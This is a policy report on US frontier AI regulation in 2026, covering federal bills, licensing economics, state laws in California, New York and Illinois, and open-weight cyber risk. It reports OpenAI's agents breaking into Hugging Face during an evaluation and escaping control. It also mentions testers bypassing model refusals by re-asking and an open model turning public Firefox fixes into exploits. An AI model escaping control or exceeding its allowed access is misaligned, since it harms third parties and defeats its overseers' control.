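In November, Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that the new version would override only weaker state laws and expand incident reporting. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

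The American AI Security Act would make the review in Trump's June order compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models, along with information about their training, safety tests and release plans. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyber attacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Substantial modifications would trigger another review.

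Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Trahan prefers to put AI safety under the Commerce Department, where the public can watch, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chose the Energy Department instead. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make the department test the most powerful models before release, with steep daily fines for developers that didn't take part.

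Other proposals focus on shutting down AI systems or pausing their development. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the technical ability to turn off their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after certain catastrophic incidents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until Congress set up an agency to protect the public.

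None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. In September Obernolte still thought a combined package might be ready for a vote that month, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress takes office in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

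The Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would need four Republican votes there. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require the votes of at least 11 Republican senators and, if the Democrats stay at 259, 31 Republican representatives. Trump has opposed restrictions on American AI companies, so a law he disliked would need far more Republican support than any of these bills has so far.

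### The case for a release licence

Supporters of licensing argue that a developer may be unable to pay for all the harm its model causes. Suppose a release would earn the developer $2 billion in profit and give its customers $3 billion in benefits, but would also have a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, twice the total benefit. But a developer with $100 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so even if courts made it pay everything it had, its expected loss would be only $1 billion. Because that is less than its $2 billion profit, the developer would still expect to gain from a release that leaves society worse off on average.

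These figures are invented, and sceptics object that nobody has shown that a real model poses such a risk. Statements from developers can't settle the matter. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in 2025 that there was a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to AP, but that is a personal forecast and doesn't concern any particular model. The tests on simulated networks are better evidence that models can help attackers, although they don't show that one release could do $1 trillion in damage. The argument also holds for less extreme figures, whenever the possible damage to outsiders exceeds what the developer could pay or victims can't prove which model an attacker used.

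Supporters also have to show that acting after release would be too late. This is convincing for open-weight models, since nobody can recall the copies, but less so for hosted models, which the provider can withdraw within hours, as Anthropic did in June. Even after a withdrawal, though, attackers keep any working attack code they have already written with the model.

A release licence also comes too late to prevent some harms. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a rule about public release wouldn't have stopped them. To cover such cases, a licence would have to apply to internal use or training, so officials would have to supervise experiments inside the company. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could cover internal use without requiring a licence for every experiment, but only if officials learned of the danger in time.

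The most serious objection is that tests are too weak to support a verdict on a model's safety. Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the necessary evaluation methods and certified assessors don't yet exist. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that few people think anyone can certify a model as truly safe, because safety evaluations depend on lessons from past mistakes.

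How much this matters depends on what officials do with the result. Suppose five models in 100 are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. It would flag four of the five dangerous models and nine or ten of the other 95. Most flagged models would be harmless, so permanently banning all of them would be poor policy. But only about one in 86 of the models that passed would be dangerous, compared with one in 20 before the test. Officials could therefore use the test to decide which models need closer examination or better safeguards before release.

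A licence could therefore certify something narrower than safety, for example that a model can't take over a defended test network, or that its safeguards withstood 1,000 hours of expert attack. Cyber tests can support such conditions better than biology tests can. Some customers would probably still treat any licence as a guarantee of safety, and a developer might cite it in court after an accident. Congress could limit the second problem by stating in the law that a licence is no defence against a claim for damages.

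Another objection is that licences protect established companies from competition. If an application cost $20 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on the application, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 40%. An established company can also sell its older models while it waits for a licence, but a start-up may have nothing else to sell. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave critics a reason for suspicion in May 2023, when he told senators that he favoured creating an agency to license the most capable models.

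OpenAI has since moved away from that position. Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes the company's June 2026 proposal, in which CAISI's role is to evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but "not to approve or block deployments". Anthropic's draft bill would also leave it to a judge to decide whether to suspend a model. If licences mainly benefited the leading developers, one would expect them to lobby for licensing. But they may have concluded that they would lose more from delays than they would gain from weaker competition.

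The cost to start-ups also depends heavily on who needs a licence. A developer that spends $1 billion on AI could afford a $20 million application, which would add 2% to its costs. Delay would hurt it more, so a narrow scope and a firm deadline would do more for competition than a lower fee. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a much broader charter system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that every AI company would need a charter, renewed every ten years, and that Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more. Her plan would also force companies to separate AI infrastructure from AI systems, which would weaken some incumbents. But a start-up whose value passed $1 billion might need a vote in Congress to stay in business, and large companies would usually be better at winning such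 votes.

Licensing also requires an agency that can finish reviews on time and treat developers impartially. De Mooy accepts pre-release review in principle but distinguishes a governance process with published thresholds, time limits and accountability from discretion based on relationships. She points out that encryption export rules have long specified publicly which key lengths trigger them, while the government's assessment methods have stayed secret. A licensing agency could likewise publish which AI abilities require review but keep the test questions secret. Dean Ball, who wrote about vetting with Frazier, also prefers a civilian agency that tests mostly in the open. In comments quoted by Zvi, he warned that classified testing could become a licensing system that Congress never approved.

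Legislators who set a deadline for government testing must decide whether a developer can release its model if the deadline passes. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could release its model if the NSA ran out of time, so if the agency had too few testers, the law would only delay releases by 60 days. Without that clause, an official could block a model indefinitely by doing nothing. American drug law combines the two approaches. A company can normally begin human trials 30 days after it applies unless the regulator objects, but it can't sell the drug until the regulator approves it.

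Congress could likewise treat hosted and open-weight models differently. If the NSA missed its deadline, a developer could offer hosted access to a limited group of customers, since officials could still stop that access. Publishing the weights would require explicit approval, because publication can't be reversed. This rule would fit the evidence better than a single licence for every release, but it would bind only developers within reach of American law, so a foreign developer could still publish an equally capable model.

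## US states as regulators

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models, but three states have. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 will take effect a year later. National security is normally a federal responsibility, and states have no foreign intelligence services. But states have a general power to protect their residents' health and safety, and they can regulate companies that operate or sell within their borders unless federal law prevents it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have headquarters in California and sell in every state.

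When Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling to, Capitol News Illinois reported. Pritzker is a Democrat criticising Republicans, but Anthropic, which these laws regulate, has made a similar argument. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the company would prefer federal rules but backed SB 53 in 2025 because AI development would continue while Washington tried to agree on them.

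### What the three laws require

California passed SB 53 a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Experts Newsom convened recommended an approach known as "trust but verify". The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that under this approach, developers design their own precautions because they have much of the expertise. They disclose the evidence behind those precautions, and public bodies check their claims.

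Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what precautions it then takes and how it protects unreleased weights. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, the same threshold as in the FRONTIER Act. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. Every three months, it normally sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger national security, but must describe what they left out and keep the full text for five years.

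Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. They have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition of a critical safety incident leaves out some that matter most for national security. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, the developer would have to report the theft only once it had led to death, injury or a catastrophe. The same condition applies to loss of control. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without physically hurting anyone, so OpenAI probably didn't have to report that attack under SB 53, unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

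An analysis for the California Legislature shows that legislators narrowed this definition by amendment. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The fine alone would hardly deter a large developer, though a company might fear the publicity more. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic information about new models, but SB 53 sets no penalty if they don't.

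SB 53 also prohibits developers from punishing certain employees who warn the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments that narrowed the protection and excluded contractors. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but not necessarily of a danger that breaks no law.

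New York's original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The amended law cut these to $1 million and $3 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* found that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. But New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in its Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must file a statement with the department before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and must pay a share of the cost of running this system, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. New York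 will therefore have something close to a specialist AI regulator, which can change its rules without waiting for the legislature.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois used the same template. But Illinois also requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor each year to check that they comply with the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) found no equivalent requirement in the other two states.

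| State law | In force | Main addition | Maximum penalty | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Published frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Reports within 72 hours and an office that can make rules | $1 million, then $3 million | Department of Financial Services and attorney general |
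| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 | Annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general |

Compulsory audits depend on competent auditors, and two California bills from 2025 addressed this in different ways. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed that private bodies approved by the attorney general certify developers' models, which would give developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. This would reward developers for accepting scrutiny, but a careless certifier could leave a victim without compensation. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct. A register would make bad auditors easier to spot, but it wouldn't prove that the others were competent. SB 53 contains neither mechanism. California will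 need qualified auditors in any case, because in September 2026 Newsom signed a law that requires independent child-safety audits for companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

### California's case against OpenAI

In August 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and in late September he subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November, in what Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* described as the first state lawsuit over cyber attacks by AI agents.

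The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the public-nuisance statute. The state alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by promising strict control over its tests while it missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

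Public nuisance is a less certain basis for the case. The doctrine traditionally covers hazards such as polluted water, but California cities and counties used it against lead paint makers, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to extend it to an opioid manufacturer. Bonta will have to persuade a judge that badly guarded tests inside a company similarly endanger the public.

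California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That could cost the company far more than a fine under SB 53. Such an order would also give a state judge more control over OpenAI's internal testing than CAISI has. But the judge would have to decide what safe testing means, and California has no equivalent of UK AISI to advise the court.

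The lawsuit may also produce information, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over documents. Bonta's office says the company hasn't answered detailed questions about other incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If other developers share that problem, they could face similar suits. Several attorneys general are already investigating breaches tied to OpenAI's models, and in November Democrats won the attorney general's office in five more states, including Texas and Ohio, according to Lau and colleagues.

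### The argument for barring state laws

Federal law can override state law, a principle called pre-emption. Supporters of pre-emption for frontier AI want Congress to stop states from regulating these models. They argue that the harms cross state borders, that national security is a federal responsibility, and that conflicting state rules slow American developers in their competition with China.

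The harms of AI can cross state borders. A model hosted in Oregon could help someone in Florida attack a hospital in Ohio, and none of those states could deal with that alone. But state rules can also benefit people elsewhere, since a developer that publishes its safety framework for California makes it available to everyone. The drawback is that people in Texas may have to live with California's restrictions, although they can't vote for its legislators. That is a fair democratic complaint, but the Supreme Court has been reluctant to turn it into a legal rule. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it rejected a challenge to a California law on how farmers house pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states.

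National security would be a strong argument against state licensing of models, because state officials normally can't see classified intelligence about foreign attackers or run tests based on it. But the three laws mostly require documents and incident reports, which officials can collect without a security clearance. SB 53 also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer.

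A better objection is that state offices will hold confidential reports on the most dangerous models, and each office gives foreign spies another target. California limits access to staff who need the information and exempts the reports from its public-records law, but an emergency office may struggle to defend them against a foreign intelligence service. Still, states and cities run much of the response when a hospital or water system fails, so they have a practical use for early warnings. An employee can also take a warning to a state attorney general if federal officials ignore it, perhaps because their own agency wants the model.

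The claim that state rules conflict doesn't describe the existing frontier laws well. Two laws conflict when a company can't obey one without breaking the other. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and California's ordinary one. California can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard, and according to Davis Polk, New York can too. Skadden sees an emerging "patchwork", but Crowell & Moring concluded that the three states had created "essentially a national framework".

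Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that favours a single national standard. Asked about the problem at a debate on 1 December, he pointed to states that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal data they need to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This difficulty is real but has little to do with weapons or cyber attack. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports the group's estimate that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

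Future laws could be a heavier burden. If a developer with $500 million in annual revenue had to spend $5 million a year complying with each distinct state law, three such laws would take 3% of its revenue and fifty would take half. If the states keep copying one another, though, the developer can file the same framework in every state.

Competition with China adds little to the case against the three existing state laws, because none of them requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. Under SB 53, a developer can publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model. Federal officials caused the delays to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026.

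Even if all these claims were true, they would support a federal law with its own duties, not a ban on state laws with no replacement. California and Illinois apply this reasoning to their own cities, as each bars local rules on the subject but replaced them with a state law. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, said in the December debate that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave direct conflicts to ordinary pre-emption. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. But he plans to reintroduce a Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports, which is consistent with his position only if the bill is a stopgap until Congress acts.

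### What a president can do without Congress

Under the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override state laws that conflict with them. Congress can displace state law explicitly, or it can regulate a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for the states. A state law also gives way if it obstructs Congress's purpose or if a company can't comply with both state and federal law. Federal agencies can displace state law through regulations, but only within the powers that Congress has given them. An executive order mainly instructs federal officials, so Trump can't use one to repeal SB 53 or excuse a developer from obeying it.

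Presidents have somewhat more power to override state law in foreign affairs. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose Holocaust-era policies, because it interfered with the president's agreements with foreign governments. But in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court held that President George W. Bush couldn't use a memorandum to make Texas courts comply with an international ruling. An AI agreement with China might therefore displace a state disclosure rule that clashed with it, but a presidential statement that state laws are burdensome would not.

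Trump has instead used lawsuits and money. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he had the Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to contest state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). To get a state law struck down, the department has to show a court that the law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. A state can keep its law and give up the money, or argue in court that only Congress can attach such a condition.

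In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC, an advocacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law. Its objection is sound to the extent that a policy statement only explains how an agency interprets the law. A judge would still have to find the conflict in a statute or a valid regulation.

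By late November, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI had sued over Colorado's law, which concerned discrimination by AI systems more than national security. Colorado replaced the law with a weaker version in May, before any court ruled. The lawsuits may have contributed, but legislators had already postponed the law in 2025 because they were dissatisfied with it.

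Companies can also challenge state laws on grounds other than pre-emption. In a separate suit described in Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta*, xAI is trying to block a California law that makes developers publish information about their training data. According to LawAI, the company argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation. That argument would be harder to make against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets.

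The White House may have achieved more in Utah, where it used no legal power. Fiefia's bill, HB 286, had cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The timing suggests that the letter mattered, especially since Republicans control the state. Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary that June, with 69.5% of the vote.

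### From a moratorium to a floor

Congress could pre-empt the three frontier laws but has not done so. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The House draft of June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would pre-empt only state laws on AI development, for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

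Even so, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft, warning that technology companies would use the provision to challenge other state laws in court. Fiefia, a signatory, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". At UK AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about 200-fold in three years (2^(36/4.7) ≈ 202).

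The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. The bill would preserve laws that apply to businesses generally, so Bonta could probably still have sued OpenAI for deception and nuisance.

Trahan's revised version would instead displace only weaker state laws, according to a summary she published on 19 November. Like the federal minimum wage, it would set a floor that states could exceed. New York and Illinois could go further than Congress, but companies might still face different rules in different states. The full text was not yet public in late November.

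Which state rules survive depends on how officials or judges decide whether a state law is weaker than the federal one. The July version of the bill gave developers 72 hours to report an incident. California's ordinary 15-day deadline is clearly weaker, but its 24-hour deadline for imminent danger might be stronger. Illinois requires an annual audit of every developer above $500 million in revenue, whereas the federal bill would require continuing assessment of whether precautions are adequate, but only for the very largest developers. If judges compared the laws duty by duty, a developer might have to follow a mixture of federal and state rules. If they compared whole laws, a state might lose several strong provisions because of one weak one. Congress could prevent some of these disputes by specifying in the bill how to compare the laws and which body does so.

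## Security and commercial openness

The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois let developers sell a model to anyone and publish its weights. Developers and federal officials have nonetheless restricted access to models, and critics say these restrictions sacrifice openness to security. But openness in AI covers at least five practices: letting anyone download a model's weights; keeping the weights but selling hosted access to whoever pays; selling to customers abroad; publishing research, including test results and descriptions of how a model was built; and employing foreign staff and letting them work with the developer's most capable models.

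A measure can restrict one of these and leave others alone:

| Measure | What it restricted | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General sale | Use by chosen partners, later including some abroad |
| The Commerce Department's first letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Use of two models by foreign customers and foreign staff | On paper, sale to Americans |
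| The AI Diffusion Rule's entry for model weights, 2025 (unenforced) | Export of closed weights | Published weights |
| Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Downloads, for two weeks | Publication of the model's hacking scores |
| CAISI's halt to publishing, 2026 | Published research | Sales and downloads |

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, announced on 14 August that it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It released the weights after two weeks of testing with vetted security partners.

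A restriction on one group can also lead to restrictions on others. The June letter covered only foreigners, but Anthropic withdrew both models from Americans too. The second letter then allowed Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again before ordinary customers could.

American export rules have been most lenient towards open-weight models, whose release nobody can reverse. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that these models have so far escaped export restrictions because officials can't practically contain a model once its developer has published it. Hosted models are much easier to control, so they have faced more restrictions.

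### Giving defenders access first

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Under the project, Anthropic gave selected organisations hosted access to Mythos Preview for defensive work and kept the model off general sale. Fortune (2026) listed Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies taking part. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in free use of the model.

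The best-known result came from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Firefox 150, released that month, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had found, according to a Mozilla post quoted in Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Two versions earlier, Mozilla had fixed 22 vulnerabilities found by an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively," in a post quoted in TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026).

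The jump from 22 to 271 overstates the difference between the two models. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives part of the credit to Mozilla's staff, who had become much better at steering the models and filtering out false alarms. But R&D World reported that another partner, Cloudflare, which carries and protects internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and that its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. By early June the partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

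These totals don't show what the same companies would have found without Mythos Preview. One study compared 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese technology firms, since the programme excludes Chinese companies. According to a summary reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, the 13 firms disclosed about 120% more flaws than the comparison implied they would have otherwise, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month on a base of 29. But Anthropic had chosen those 13, and they differ from a typical Chinese technology firm in many ways. When the researchers compared them with 26 large non-Chinese firms, the gain fell to about 40%. The smaller figure is more believable because the companies are more alike. Both figures count disclosed flaws, some of which may not have been fixed.

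Some of the benefit reached companies outside the programme. Freelance bug hunters who had worked on the 13 firms' code moved on to other companies' software, according to the same summary. Mozilla's fixes to Firefox also protect every user who installs the update.

Organisations that run their own specialised software gain less from repairs to Firefox or Windows. The first Glasswing group had few members from power, water, health care, communications and hardware. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, many of them from those industries. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was reportedly seeking access in April, according to BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Identifies 271 Vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox*.

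Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need tools of this kind. Even if only 200,000 did, the 200 or so partners would be about 0.1% of them. But many partners write software that others depend on, and Anthropic estimates that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Daybreak. That spring it limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved security partners, and it restricted a life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, over concerns about biological weapons. On 5 November it announced GPT-6 Cyber for selected customers. Security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were already using the model.

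### How long the head start lasts

Restricted access gives defenders an advantage until attackers can use an equally capable model without effective safeguards. A second hosted model doesn't necessarily end that advantage, because its developer can still filter requests and close accounts. OpenAI could do both with GPT-5.5, which had similar cyber skills to Mythos Preview and came out in the same month. The advantage ends more clearly when an open-weight model becomes equally capable.

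Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months in general ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent leading model that was not significantly better. This standard is lenient because an open model can count as having caught up with a slightly lower score. When the researchers required a higher score, the lag grew to six months. They warned that the true gap may be larger, because open-weight developers seem to tune their models more heavily to public tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

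General ability includes many skills that don't matter for hacking. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten in most of 2025. Both ends of the new range come from one model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. Open models may therefore be closer to the frontier on single skills than on long attacks, although UK AISI has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks and treats the network results as weaker evidence.

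The lag between open and closed models may no longer be shrinking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated on 16 October that GLM-5.3, the leading open model, was at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI and UK AISI use different tests, so the change from July could also be due to how the lag was measured. In December, the NCSC's Peter Haigh cited a lag of four to six months.

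A lag of a few months can also mean a large gap in ability when leading models improve quickly. If the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimated in February, a model four months behind can complete tasks about 55% as long as the leader's, and a model seven months behind can complete tasks about 36% as long.

A few months can determine whether defenders repair a flaw before attackers can use it. Suppose that defenders with restricted access find a flaw in month one and take until month six to write a repair and install it on every affected computer. Attackers using a rival open-weight model that could find the same flaw would be too late if the model arrived in month seven, but would have two months to use the flaw if it arrived in month four.

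| Flaw found | Flaw closed everywhere | If the rival arrives in month four | If the rival arrives in month seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month one | Month six | Exposed for two months | Closed a month early |
| Month two | Month seven | Exposed for three months | Closed just in time |
| Month three | Month eight | Exposed for four months | Exposed for one month |

If repairs take five months and a rival arrives in month seven, defenders can close in time only the flaws found in the first two months. If the rival arrives in month four, they would have to cut the repair time to three months to close even the first flaw. Cutting it from five months to three helps defenders as much as delaying the rival by two months, and a government can support faster repairs without restricting anyone's model. Anthropic says that verifying, disclosing and repairing flaws is now the bottleneck because the models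 find them so quickly. Z.ai's two-week delay would have been far too short for a repair that takes five months.

Attackers can often learn about a flaw from its repair, whereas the example assumes they have to discover it themselves. Software companies that develop in public usually publish a change to their code before the update reaches every user, and an attacker can study the change to work out what was wrong. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who are slow to update, but the changed code is public.

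*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test of the open model GLM-5.3. The researchers told the model which version of Firefox to attack and gave it the public code changes made since that version came out. For about $1,000 per attack, it built attacks that let a malicious web page read files on a visitor's computer without a click. A Russian news report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), adds that the attacks worked on all six Firefox releases tested and took 12 to 48 hours to develop. Each attack also used an unpublished flaw, so the public fixes alone weren't enough. The researchers told Mozilla, which fixed that flaw on 27 October. A similar attempt on Google's Chrome failed despite about $100,000 of spending.

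The five months in the example therefore contain two risks. While the software maker writes the repair in private, attackers need a model good enough to find the flaw. Once the repair is public, a weaker model may be enough to attack anyone who hasn't installed it. If the maker publishes in month two and some hospitals don't update until month six, those hospitals could be exposed for four months, even if the rival doesn't arrive until month seven. A company can reduce this second risk by finishing most of its work before publishing and then distributing the update quickly, which is much easier for a web browser than for a water company's pumps.

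### Whether to restrict open weights

Supporters of restrictions on open weights argue first that a release can't be undone. The developer can publish a safer version, but people who want the old one can keep it.

The safeguards on recent open models have also been weak. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused UK AISI's short cyber tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. In the summary of its assessment, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 would help develop attack code and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than comparable American models. Within days of GLM-5.2's release, users of Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak, Axios reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and its safeguards didn't block attack work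 either, The Decoder reported.

Some capabilities also favour attackers. A defender has to repair every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one that somebody missed. The imbalance could be worse in biology, because defenders have nothing as quick as a software update, and even a fast vaccine programme takes many months. But the laboratory evidence on how much models help novices is much weaker than the evidence on hacking, so a rule based on biological risk would rest more on the scale of a possible disaster than on the measured effect of models.

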